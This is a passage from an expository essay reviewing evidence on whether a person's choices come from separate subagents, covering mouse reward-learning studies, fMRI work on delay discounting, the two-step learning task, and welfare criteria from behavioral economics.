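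One drive may be enough to explain how the mice in the arena behave. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes 159 sequences from the same experiment using a single reward function whose values vary at random. Its average rewards correlate with the mice's measured dopamine levels at around 0.3, while the correlations for SWIRL's five drives range from 0.04 to 0.48. The two analyses prepared the data differently, so these numbers don't show which is right, but they give little support for five drives over one.

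### Who names the drives

The algorithms produce tables of rewards, which researchers then name. Some of these names have a firm basis. SWIRL was not given the water port's location, yet one of its reward maps gave the port a high reward, so calling that map "water" describes a pattern in the data.

Ashwood and colleagues name the drive that takes thirsty mice back to the entrance after a place, "home", while Zhu and colleagues name a similar one after a motive, "tired". But a mouse might return because it is tired, because it feels safer there, or because it has drunk enough. These motives would call for different help, since a tired mouse needs rest and a frightened one needs shelter.

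"Explore" is an even looser name. Ashwood and colleagues also studied ten mice that had free access to water, and found a map with a very low score for home and a very high score for one place near it. They call the map "explore" because a mouse following it goes into the maze, but "leave home" would fit just as well.

### People walking among targets and obstacles

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) chose the drives before fitting anything. They had 25 students wearing headsets cross a virtual room that contained a gray path to the exit, 12 blue targets and 12 red obstacles. The instructions were to follow the path only, to follow it and avoid the obstacles, to follow it and collect the targets, or to do all three. Each student crossed the room four times under each instruction.

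The model has one module for the path, one for the targets and one for the obstacles. An object at distance *d* contributes

*r*γ^*d*

to the value of a direction, where *r* is the module's reward and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the object's influence fades with distance. Obstacles have a negative *r*. The model adds up the contributions of all the objects and predicts that the person takes the direction with the highest total. When the students were doing all three tasks, the average estimates were *r* = 0.18 and γ = 0.77 for targets, and *r* = 0.40 and γ = 0.94 for the path. A target three units away then contributes about 0.08, and a point on the path at the same distance about 0.33.

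Zhang and colleagues estimated these numbers from three of a student's four crossings and tested them on the fourth, which had a new arrangement of objects. The table shows the average angle between the predicted direction and the one the student took. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
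| Three modules, *r* and γ estimated | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
| Three modules, only γ estimated | 17.7° | 27.7° | 30.0° | 29.8° |
| No modules, fixed γ | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |

The modular models predict far better than the model without modules, but this doesn't show that people have three drives. The model without modules had to learn about every combination of objects from only about 100 moves per crossing, so it may have done worse because it had too little data. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare different numbers of modules. Their method can remove a module by shrinking its reward to zero, but it can't add one that wasn't on the original list. They also didn't test a switching model, and they acknowledge that another way of combining the modules might explain people's choices better.

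Their best evidence for the modules comes from changing the instructions. They predicted the estimates for the task with targets, obstacles and a path from the target module in the task with targets, the obstacle module in the task with obstacles, and the average of the two path modules.

| Source of the rewards | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from the two simpler tasks | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
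| Estimated from the task with all three | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

The obstacle rewards are shown without their minus signs. The close match suggests these modules keep roughly the same relative strength when a person must use them together, at least on average. Modules for things the student was told to ignore were less stable.

An intervention like an instruction could have helped with Felix, because it changes the importance of one goal in a known way. It worked here partly because Zhang and colleagues assumed that each module responds to only one kind of object, which rules out shifting value from one module to another. That assumption is plausible for blue spheres and red cubes, but it would be harder to defend for comfort and achievement, since the same evening on the sofa can affect both.

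## Brain evidence for two decision systems

Zhang and colleagues inferred their students' modules from how the students walked. A brain scan might show more directly which systems a person has, because two divisions that predict the same behavior can still predict different brain activity. When Bénabou and Pycia divided Emma into a planner and a doer, they suggested the two might be the prefrontal cortex and the limbic system, a group of deeper regions involved in emotion and reward. Two years later, Samuel McClure and three colleagues used a brain scanner to look for two such systems.

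### Money today and money next month

In 2004 McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people with fMRI, which estimates activity in each brain region from changes in blood oxygen. Each person chose repeatedly between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount at least two weeks later. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and the payment dates from the same day to six weeks away. At the end, each person received the money from one of their choices, picked at random.

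McClure and colleagues expected the two parameters in quasi-hyperbolic discounting to come from different parts of the brain. They predicted that limbic regions would produce β, the special weight on the present, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected regions would produce δ, the steady discounting of all dates. They found two sets of regions that seemed to fit this prediction.

| System | Pattern of activity | Main regions |
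|---|---|---|
| β | Higher when one option was money today | Ventral striatum, medial orbitofrontal cortex, medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate cortex |
| δ | Similar at every delay, higher for difficult choices | Lateral prefrontal cortex, lateral orbitofrontal cortex, parietal cortex |

When people turned down money today for a larger amount later, the δ regions were more active than the β regions. When they took the money today, the two sets were about equally active.

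In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported that three of the β regions also respond to delayed money. Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) describe the experiment in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*. Ten people each made 576 to 720 choices between $20 immediately and a larger amount after six hours to six months. They received each payment by debit card on the promised date.

The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how fast that person discounts money. In a hyperbolic curve, an amount *A* after a delay *D* is worth

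*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where a larger *k* means less patience. The least patient person's *k* was more than ten times the most patient person's. The researchers then searched the scans for activity that followed each person's own curve, and found it in the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex. None of these regions discounted money faster or slower than the person did, and they didn't differ from one another.

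### Why the same regions fit both accounts

Suppose Iris has a *k* of 0.25 per week. The table compares a region that tracks what $20 is worth to her with a region that responds only to money she can have today.

| Activity when she is offered $20 | Today | In 2 weeks | In 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region that tracks her value | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Region that responds only to today | 20 | 0 | 0 |

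Both regions are most active when the money is available today, so both would count as β regions in McClure and colleagues' analysis. Glimcher and colleagues make this objection, and argue that finding an impulsive system would require showing that a region discounts faster than the person's choices do, or that different regions discount at different rates.

McClure and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They repeated their analysis with a correction for the value of the options, and the results held. But the correction assumed that everyone discounts at a constant 7.5 percent per week. At that rate, $20 loses almost as much value in the second two weeks as in the first two, whereas for Iris it loses twice as much in the first two as in the second. The correction could therefore leave some extra activity for money available today, even in a region that only tracks value.

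A better test is whether the region responds differently to two delayed rewards. *Delay discounting without decision-making* reports that the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the amygdala responded no differently to money in 10 days than to money in 100 days. A region that tracked Iris's value would respond more than three times as strongly to the earlier payment. This favors McClure and colleagues, whose β regions also hadn't responded differently to delays of two weeks and a month. However, the participants were classifying rewards rather than choosing between them, so they may have ignored the difference between the delays.

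### Adding two months to everything

In a second experiment, Glimcher and colleagues added 60 days to both options in some of the choices. If quasi-hyperbolic discounting is right, people should be much more patient in these choices. Someone with Emma's β of ½ and δ of 1 would give up $20 today only for more than $40 later. If the $20 were 60 days away, β would shrink both amounts equally, and the same person would wait for anything above $20.

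The participants were no more patient when the choices started in two months than when they started today. For each person, the same hyperbolic curve fit both sets of choices. Glimcher and colleagues conclude that people want money as soon as possible, whether that means now or in 60 days. This finding is hard to reconcile with the common report that someone who prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow will wait the extra day if both payments are a year away. If the finding holds generally, the β–δ formula is wrong about behavior, regardless of the scan results.

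The scans also complicate the one-system account, because the value regions were less active overall when every option was at least 60 days away, even though people made the same trade-offs between dates as before. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, interpret this as value on a more absolute scale and describe the value regions as a "final common pathway" to choice.

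A common pathway could still carry the combined output of several competing parts. If Felix's brain computed the values of fitness and comfort in separate places and added them before the result reached the striatum, a scan of the striatum would show only the total. Evidence for a single value signal therefore counts against two systems that each control behavior directly, but not against separate parts that contribute to the signal.

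### Eighty studies later

*A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) combined 80 fMRI studies of people making such choices, with 3,235 participants in total. It tested which comparisons show activity in the same brain areas from one study to the next.

| Comparison | Studies included | Where results agreed | Studies that found nothing |
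|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed reward worth more to the person | 24 | Striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate | 2 |
| Money available today | 9 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Not given |
| Difficult choice | 18 | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, insula | Not given |
| Person chose the sooner reward | 14 | One small dorsomedial prefrontal cluster | 20 |
| Person chose the later reward | 24 | Motor and visual cortex | 15 |

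The second row is close to McClure and colleagues' original comparison, and their result partly holds up. But a region that tracks value would produce the same result. The last two rows are a harder test for a theory in which one system pushes people toward the sooner reward and another toward the later one. The regions that theory predicts don't appear in either row. Even the motor result may only reflect which finger people used, since most of the studies behind it had people choose the later reward with the middle finger and the sooner one with the index finger.

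Lakhani and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't support separate systems for impulsive and patient choices. One of them, Kable, is a party to the dispute, but they registered their plan in advance, and a second statistical method gave much the same results. Their analysis uses only the locations of peak activity, so it could miss weak effects spread over large regions.

Another meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, did find consistent activity for impulsive choices, in regions including the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. These regions largely overlapped with the ones that track value. It found no consistent activity for patient choices. The two reviews differ on whether impulsive choices have a recognizable pattern of brain activity, but neither found a separate system for patience.

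*Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* used a finer method, in which a computer program distinguished choices of immediate rewards from choices of delayed ones by their patterns of brain activity. The program was right 76 percent of the time. The most informative areas were in both the value and cognitive control networks, so both networks carry information about the choice, but a region can carry this information without favoring either option.

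Brain data don't settle how many systems to count either. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* found that the connections between brain regions didn't show whether there are one or two systems. It suggests that a model with three components, for evaluating options, exerting self-control and imagining future outcomes, describes the regions better. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model with five systems, including one for recognizing objects and one for moving. The system for moving doesn't plausibly have wants of its own, so a brain system isn't necessarily a subagent.

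The two-system account remains common in medicine. *The effect of stress on delay discounting in female patients*, a study of bulimia and alcohol use disorder, attributes the comparison of rewards to a β system and a δ system. A clinician who accepts this account might try to strengthen the δ system, the more patient of the two, while one who accepts a single value signal might try to make future rewards seem more valuable.

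### Two spaceships

A second dispute concerns how people learn from rewards. Psychologists distinguish model-free learning, which repeats actions that were rewarded before, from model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. The first resembles habit and the second planning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task to tell them apart in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

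Suppose Iris chooses between two spaceships. Ship A goes to the red planet 70 percent of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, while ship B does the reverse. On each planet she makes a second choice, which may earn her a coin. The chance that each choice earns a coin changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

One day ship A makes its rare trip to the blue planet, and she gets a coin there. If she learns by habit, she will take ship A again, because that trip earned her a coin. If she plans, she will switch to ship B, because it is more likely to take her back to the blue planet. The table shows how often she would repeat her choice of ship if her choice depended only on the last trip.

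| Last trip | Habit only | Planning only | Each in charge half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, coin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Usual planet, no coin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other planet, coin | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Other planet, no coin | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Researchers usually fit a model in which the two kinds of learning combine on every trip. A ship's value is

*w* · (value from planning) + (1 − *w*) · (value from habit).

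Suppose Iris values both ships and both planets at 0.5, and the coin raises her estimate of the blue planet to 0.8. Planning then gives ship A a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59 and ship B a value of 0.71. Habit raises ship A's value to 0.8 and leaves ship B's at 0.5. She favors ship B only if *w* is above about 0.71.

This is a weighted sum, like Felix's total, but the observer can't freely move value from one part to the other. The planning values must follow from the map and the habit values from past coins. If these restrictions are true of Iris, the observer can estimate *w*.

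Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both kinds of learning, and many later researchers took this as evidence that people have two systems. The study also included brain scans of the ventral striatum, which responds to prediction errors, the differences between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. The signal there reflected errors in both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as people's choices, although Daw and colleagues had expected only errors in the habit-like predictions. This result is a reason to doubt that the striatum houses a separate habit learner.

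### Planning with the wrong map

People who only plan can look as if they mix planning with habit if they misunderstand the task. Suppose Iris never relies on habit, but on half of the rare trips she concludes that the two ships have swapped routes. If ship A takes her to the blue planet and she finds a coin, she takes ship A again because she thinks it now goes there. If she finds no coin, she switches ships. On the other half of the rare trips, she chooses as someone with the correct map would.

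She repeats her choice half the time after a rare trip, whether or not she got a coin, but after a usual trip she repeats it only if she got one. These are the percentages in the last column of the table, so an observer who looked only at the last trip would conclude that habit and planning share control.

This example is invented, but Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, demonstrate the general problem with simulations. The idea came from an experiment in which they improved the instructions with stories about spaceships or magic carpets that gave a reason for the rare trips. The two versions had 21 and 24 participants (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, an earlier report of the work). With the stories, people mostly planned, and simple habit-like learning had little or no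 influence. Hare and Feher da Silva therefore wondered whether people in earlier studies had been planning based on a wrong understanding of the task. They reanalyzed published data and found signs that people often misunderstand it.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of taking a learner with no map for a planner. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) show in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes to the task's design can make such learners produce the pattern taken as a sign of planning.

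Someone who believes in two systems can explain the effect of the stories differently. A clear story may make planning easier, so that people rely on it more and on habit less. In that case, the instructions changed *w*, and the earlier participants really were mixing planning and habit. The simulations show that the earlier results could have arisen without such a mixture, but they can't show that every participant who looked like a mixture was planning with a wrong model of the task.

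### When people know better

There is also evidence that people can know the structure of a task without basing their choices on it. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) report this in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, which used computer mouse tracking to study what people had learned about a task.

Such people may be making a sensible choice. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gives people little incentive to plan. If planning brings almost no extra reward, someone who wants to save effort has a reason to use a simpler method. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, find that people's choice of strategy depends on the demands of the environment. This finding fits two systems with something that allocates control between them, but it also fits one agent who has two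 methods and picks the easier one when it is good enough.

Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, addressed the challenge about instructions by making people answer every question of a quiz about the rules correctly before starting. The rules were that a wizard buys colored leaves and cares only about their color, while the wind decides whether a leaf lands on the left or the right. Yet when two new colors came up, people chose the same side again 47 percent of the time after a reward and 44 percent of the time after no reward.

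The effect is small. In a model that splits weight between color and side, the 254 people who heard the story gave color about 0.94 and side about 0.06. The 250 people with plain instructions gave color about 0.87, though the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. In another experiment, 158 people practiced the story version for three days, and the influence of side didn't fade. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found the same effect when they reanalyzed data from 50 people who had done the two-step task with a clear story.

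These results make it hard to attribute all habit-like learning to confusion. But they don't refute the claim that people with clear instructions mostly plan. Learning about the wrong feature differs from learning which ship led to a reward, and participants still gave most of the weight to the right feature.

Even if both kinds of learning are real, they may not be separate enough to count as two parts. *Retrospective model based inference guides model free credit assignment* concludes that people use their map to work out afterward which action earned a reward, and that habit-like learning then strengthens that action. Other researchers describe similar behavior without the two systems. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines whether people who seem to learn by habit are really repeating a whole sequence of actions as a single unit, and *Active inference and the two-step task* applies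 a different theory of choice to data from the task.

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* offers a more general defense of the two-system view. It proposes that a mind would have a simple way of acting alongside a complex one because short descriptions of behavior are useful. If this is right, two systems could arise for efficiency, without either having its own goals.

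### Interventions

Unlike a list of choices, a theory about mechanism predicts the effects of brain damage. If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex belonged to an impulsive system, damage to it should make people more patient. If it carried a value that all choices depend on, damage should make all choices less consistent, including those that don't involve delays. McClure and colleagues pointed to a different kind of case, in which prefrontal damage leaves people more drawn to immediate rewards and worse at planning. This suggests that some prefrontal regions support patience, but a person might also become impatient because they can no longer imagine the future or compare two dates.

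Brain stimulation can help distinguish these explanations. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region toward the back of the brain, outside both of McClure's systems. It concludes that the region helps people wait by focusing their attention on future events. If so, disrupting it makes a person less patient by making the future less vivid, rather than by suppressing a patient subagent.

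If planning needs working memory and habit doesn't, mental load should shift people toward habit. Ben-Artzi and colleagues found that people with less working memory learned more from the irrelevant feature, which fits this prediction. But they compared different people instead of varying the mental load on each person, so some other difference between those people could explain the result.

Experiments like these could provide an intervention that changes one part in a known way, which Felix's helper lacked. But researchers must know what the intervention changes. A story about spaceships may correct someone's map, make planning easier or make the task more interesting, and each would change *w*, or appear to change it, for a different reason.

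Gul and Pesendorfer deny that brain data could refute their theory, because it describes only choices, not how the brain produces them. Glimcher and colleagues agree, but think it unwise to ignore any observation that might improve a theory of choice. Gul and Pesendorfer's position is reasonable for someone who wants only to predict Emma's bookings, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a part of her is losing out, because that question is about more than her bookings.

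### Which systems have preferences

The two disputes concern different kinds of division. McClure's systems would have different goals, since one favors money now and the other is willing to wait. Habit and planning share a goal and differ only in how they pursue it. When habit draws Iris back to ship A, no part of her wants to ride in ship A for its own sake. Both systems are estimating which ship will earn more coins, and habit is estimating badly. A helper who told her to take ship B would therefore not be overruling any part of her. In Ben-Artzi and colleagues' experiments, participants were trying to earn money, and those who relied more on the irrelevant side earned less.

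A brain system with its own pattern of discounting is a better candidate for a part with preferences, but selective responses don't establish that it has them, since a thermostat also responds to some conditions and not others. McClure and colleagues' data fit both the claim that the striatum wants money today and the claim that it signals how much Iris wants it. To justify the first claim over the second, we would need an account of what makes a response a preference, which a scan can't provide.

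Suppose Iris takes $20 today instead of $35 in four weeks, which her curve values at $17.50. If she has two systems, her helper still has to decide whether to side with the one that would have waited. If she has a single value signal, that signal was higher for the $20, but she may regret the choice next month or wish she had locked the money away. A scan of her lateral prefrontal cortex couldn't show that the preference associated with it deserves more weight. The argument for siding with that preference would be that people judge best from a distance, and brain scans don't resolve the problem that Rasmusen's Everest climber poses for that argument.

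## Judging a person's welfare without choosing a division

Iris's helper could not tell which of her systems to side with, or even whether she has two. Some economists try to judge what is good for a person without answering such questions. One approach is to consider every division that fits the person's choices and see what those divisions have in common. Another is to compare options using only the choices, without dividing the person into parts.

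### Every division at once

Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, take the first approach. They treat each choice as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time, each with its own weight. With the help of a later account, Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, we can break the method into steps:

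1. Record what the person picks from every menu.
2. Decide which aggregation rules to allow. One option is all scoring rules, which give an option points for its place in each part's ranking.
3. Find every weighted set of rankings that reproduces the choices under at least one allowed rule.
4. Treat the rankings and their weights as relevant to welfare, but not the rule.
5. Calculate how good or bad a change could be for the person across all these sets.

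Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, repeat an example from their earlier work. Suppose Jack can keep a whole dollar, keep 75 cents and give someone else 25, or split the dollar evenly. He picks the option that leaves him more when offered any two of these, but keeps 75 cents when offered all three. They explain this with a selfish part, which ranks the options by how much Jack gets, and an other-regarding part, which ranks them in the opposite order.

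Suppose the selfish part has a weight of 0.6 and the other part has a weight of 0.4. The selfish part has more weight, so it wins whenever there are two options. With three options, suppose each part gives 1 point to its first choice, 0.7 to its second and 0 to its third. Keeping the whole dollar then scores 0.6, the even split scores 0.4, and keeping 75 cents scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.7, so Jack keeps 75 cents.

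Many other sets of parts fit too. For example, the selfish part could have a weight of 0.99 if a second choice earns 0.995 points and the remaining part ranks 75 cents first, the even split second and the whole dollar last. The table shows how much weight the parts with a given preference could have across all scoring rules, excluding cases that depend on breaking a tie.

| Preference | Least weight | Most weight |
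|---|---|---|
| Whole dollar over 75 cents | Just over 0.5 | Just under 1 |
| Whole dollar over even split | Just over 0.5 | Just under 1 |
| 75 cents over even split | Just over 0.5 | 1 |

The second row is surprising because some part of Jack must prefer the even split to the whole dollar, even though he never picks the even split. If no part did, the whole dollar would never be any part's last choice, so keeping 75 cents could beat it only by being the first choice of parts with more than half the weight. But then Jack would also keep 75 cents when his only other option was to keep the whole dollar, and he doesn't.

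A helper can learn little from these bounds. Keeping 75 cents may be better than an even split for every part of Jack, but an even split can't be better for every part. Beyond that, the helper doesn't know how much weight each side has.

Jack's choices also can't show that the model is wrong. Green and Hojman prove that almost every rule in a broad class can produce any choice function, given suitable parts. The main requirement is that moving an option up in one part's ranking never makes that option lose. Limiting the person to two parts does rule out some behavior, because the heavier part then decides every choice between two options. These choices can't run in a circle the way Dan's choices of films did.

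### How little the bounds can say

The bounds can be wide even for someone whose choices are consistent. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines a person with two options who always picks the first. Under standard welfare economics, the first is better for her. Green and Hojman's method shows only that parts with more than half the weight prefer it. The other parts may matter more to her well-being or have stronger preferences.

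Bernheim also questions the list of allowed rules. Green and Hojman say only that people choose as if they followed a rule on the list, but people may equally choose as if they followed one that isn't. Adding rules could widen the bounds but not narrow them.

Bernheim's broader worry is that economists can always invent another explanation of the same choices. We can apply one of Bernheim's examples to Emma, who decides against the burger in the morning but orders it at lunch. She may really value all dates equally and choose wrongly at lunch because of an irrational pull toward the present. Or she may really value each date half as much as the one before and choose wrongly in the morning because of irrational anxiety about the distant future. Under the second explanation, the burger's 4 units of pleasure would count as 2 in the morning and its 6 units of discomfort as 1.5, so rejecting it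 would be the mistake.

Baldiga and Green suggest narrowing the list by using the explanation with the least internal conflict. They measure conflict by how often two parts, drawn at random in proportion to their weights, would pick different options from a random menu. This answers Bernheim's first objection, because the least conflicted explanation of consistent choices is a single ranking.

Baldiga and Green's method can also help with the diner who picks chicken over steak until frog's legs are on the menu. His choices have the same pattern as Jack's, and if we allow ties, at least two pairs of equally weighted parts fit them. In both pairs, one part ranks the dishes chicken, steak, frog's legs. The other part ranks them steak, chicken, frog's legs in the first pair and steak, frog's legs, chicken in the second. The parts disagree on two of the four menus in the first pair and on three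 in the second, so the method selects the first pair, in which both parts prefer chicken to frog's legs.

But this is again a choice of division, and the diner's behavior gives no reason to prefer less conflict. Which division has less conflict can also depend on how often we expect each menu. Dan's choices of films fit either two exactly opposed parts or three parts whose rankings form a circle. The two parts have less conflict than the three if he faces all three films more than a quarter of the time, and more if he faces them less often.

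### Better means never passed over

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge welfare without using hidden preferences. They call option *x* unambiguously chosen over *y* if the person never picks *y* when *x* is available, and they treat *x* as better only in that case. The table applies this test to the diner.

| Pair | His pick from the two | His pick from all three | Which is better |
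|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken and steak | Chicken | Steak | No ranking |
| Chicken and frog's legs | Chicken | Steak | Chicken |
| Steak and frog's legs | Steak | Steak | Steak |

A host who has run out of steak should therefore serve chicken. When we divided the diner into a steak part and a chicken part, some of the divisions that fit his choices implied that the host should serve frog's legs to please the steak part. Bernheim and Rangel's approach avoids this problem, but it doesn't determine whether the host should serve chicken or steak when both are available.

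Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, as long as the person picks something from every finite menu. If *a* were better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*, the person couldn't pick anything from a menu of all three, because they would never pick *b* when *a* is available, *c* when *b* is available, or *a* when *c* is available.

For Dan, the comedy is better than the thriller, and the thriller is better than the documentary. But the comedy and the documentary are unranked, because he picks the documentary when only those two are available and the comedy when all three are.

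The criterion also ranks as many pairs of options as possible without overruling a choice. If another criterion ranked *x* above *y* even though the person sometimes picks *y* when *x* is available, it would imply that this pick was a mistake.

Choices can also depend on what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice, the default option or the order of the list. If Emma picks salad over a burger in the morning but the burger over salad at lunch, the two have no ranking. An analyst could avoid the conflict by treating "salad chosen in the morning" and "salad chosen at lunch" as different options. But if every detail of a choice became part of the option, no option would ever appear twice, and we could learn nothing from past choices about what to do next time.

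Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the features of an option from the conditions of a choice by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so its color is part of the option. If a planner chooses for Emma, she is no longer choosing at lunch, so the time of choosing is a condition. They also count hunger as part of the outcome, so a person who wants food only when hungry isn't inconsistent.

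In some cases, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives the same result as dividing a person into selves and requiring the selves to agree, but it doesn't require claiming that she has any selves. Suppose a cafeteria sometimes puts fruit first and sometimes puts dessert first, and a customer follows one ranking of the snacks under each layout. We could say that she has a fruit-first self and a dessert-first self. If we see her choose from every menu under both layouts, one snack is unambiguously chosen over another exactly when both selves prefer it.

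### Which choices to discard

A person may make some choices by mistake, and a helper has no reason to repeat them. But it is hard to identify mistakes without assuming what the person really wants. By 2016 Bernheim had revised some earlier views and proposed a framework in which the analyst first decides which choices deserve deference, then applies the criterion of unambiguous choice to those.

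Bernheim warns against a circular argument in the first step, where we define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. To avoid this, Bernheim discards a choice only if the person misunderstood how the options lead to outcomes. In one example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it. The yellow box contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. We can discard her choice of box without questioning her taste in fruit.

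*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) gives a similar example. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth chooses a worse dessert over a mince pie because he doesn't know that the pie is sweet and contains no meat. A helper who knows this can ignore his choice.

The diner's choice may also rest on a mistake. Suppose he picks chicken from the small menu only because he wrongly believes the kitchen ruins steak. We could discard that choice, correct him and ask again. If he then picks steak, steak is better for him than either of the other dishes.

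If we discard choices without replacing them, every option can end up worse than some other option. This would happen if we ignored Dan's choice from the menu of all three films, because his other choices form a cycle. The proof that rules this out wouldn't apply, since it requires a choice from every menu.

If the remaining choices still conflict, Bernheim accepts the conflict. Suppose the most someone would pay for a mug ranges from $3 to $5, depending on how we ask, and none of her answers rests on a misunderstanding. Then the mug is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. A friend shopping for her with her money should buy it at $2 and not at $6, but the criterion doesn't settle whether to buy it at $4.

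Bernheim no longer expects an exact value to exist. In his view, people often have no overall preference until they have to choose. They then weigh different aspects of their experience, and the weights can depend on the situation. He finds this more plausible than the idea that a person has multiple selves, which he compares to a mild multiple personality disorder.

### A rational agent in a shell

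Many other economists try to infer a person's true preferences from inconsistent choices. For example, some estimate how much a person overreacts to losses and misjudges probabilities, then calculate what the person would choose without these biases. Robert Sugden criticizes this approach in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, building on a 2016 article with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. In Thoma's account of the objection, the approach assumes that a person contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences and a "psychological shell" that distorts them.

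This is itself a division of the person into two parts, only one of which has preferences worth satisfying. Suppose the cafeteria customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on which comes first. We have no reason to think that removing the influence of the layout would uncover the stable preference her inner agent is supposed to have. She may like both, for different reasons, and have no other basis for choosing between them.

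Sugden includes Bernheim and Rangel in his criticism because whenever their criterion ranks two options, the ranking doesn't depend on context. He would instead count a person as better off whenever she gets a larger set of options. His criterion avoids the inner agent, but it ranks the restaurant with salad and burgers above the one with only salad, even though Emma prefers the salad-only restaurant. It also can't compare two menus unless one contains everything on the other.

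Thoma agrees with much of the objection but thinks that Bernheim and Rangel can survive it. She argues that anyone who identifies a person's interests with hidden, consistent preferences faces a dilemma:

- If the preferences are already in the person's mind, then every inconsistent choice goes against her own better judgment. This is implausible for many people who violate expected utility theory, as in the Allais paradox.
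- If they are only what she would prefer under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. Someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but that doesn't show that reading is pointless for her today.

Thoma avoids the problem by starting from more basic attitudes, such as wanting something sweet or something healthy. People form preferences by reasoning from these attitudes, and the reasoning need not lead to a single ranking. If the customer never takes licorice, wherever it is on the counter, a helper can respect that without supposing she has an inner agent. If her choice between chocolate and a banana depends on the layout, it may be indeterminate which is better for her.

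This defense works best with Bernheim's 2016 account, in which there may be no complete ranking to find. It doesn't show that consistent choices always serve a person's interests. For example, Felix always watches television on wet evenings. If we treat running in the rain and running in dry weather as different options, television is unambiguously chosen over running in the rain. Bernheim and Rangel would then give him the same advice as someone who assumed the greedy pair of planner and reward function, under which whatever he does is best for him.

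Under Bernheim's later framework, Felix's friends could challenge this advice with evidence. They could ask him how much he expects to enjoy a wet run, persuade him to try a few, and ask again afterward. They could discard his earlier choices if he had expected only half the enjoyment he got, but they would have to respect his choice if he had predicted his enjoyment accurately and still preferred to stay in. This rule rests on the normative assumption that informed choices deserve respect.

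### The price of caution

How often the criterion ranks two options depends on how consistent the person is. Suppose a man follows one ranking of ten options on 1,012 of the 1,013 menus, but picks his least favorite from the menu of all ten. That slip removes nine of his 45 pairwise rankings, because he picked his least favorite when the other nine were available. The criterion treats one slip in about a thousand choices the same way as a lasting conflict, unless we can show that he misunderstood something.

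At the other extreme, if someone picks at random once from each menu, the criterion ranks on average two thirds of the pairs when there are three options, one third when there are four, one tenth when there are five, and about one in eighty when there are six. Real people fall between these cases. But observing a person under more conditions can only remove rankings, since each new choice is another chance to find an exception. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if we include every conceivable situation, choices might become "essentially useless as a normative guide". Any rankings we get would then depend mostly on which choices we discard.

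An incomplete ranking can be enough for a friend who only wants to avoid going against Ana's choices. But it can't help a friend who wants to favor whichever part of her lost out last week, because the criterion doesn't divide her into parts. Green and Hojman's approach does, but if both divisions fit her choices, it can't show which part lost out.

Even a person's clear ranking of options may not apply when someone else makes the choice. Bernheim describes a person who always shares a prize equally because he would feel guilty about keeping it. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he wouldn't feel guilty about a choice he didn't make. We can't find out by asking him whether to let someone else decide, because he would be responsible for that decision too. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proves that when people care about the act of choosing, measuring their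 welfare from standard choice data requires assumptions that the data can't test.

Deciding which choices to discard can reintroduce a division of the person into subagents. Salad is better for Emma if we discard what she orders at lunch, but the burger is better if we discard what she decides in the morning. Her choices alone can't settle which to discard. Bernheim and Rangel note that people could argue for either, since deciding ahead of time may protect her from temptation or prevent her from appreciating the burger.

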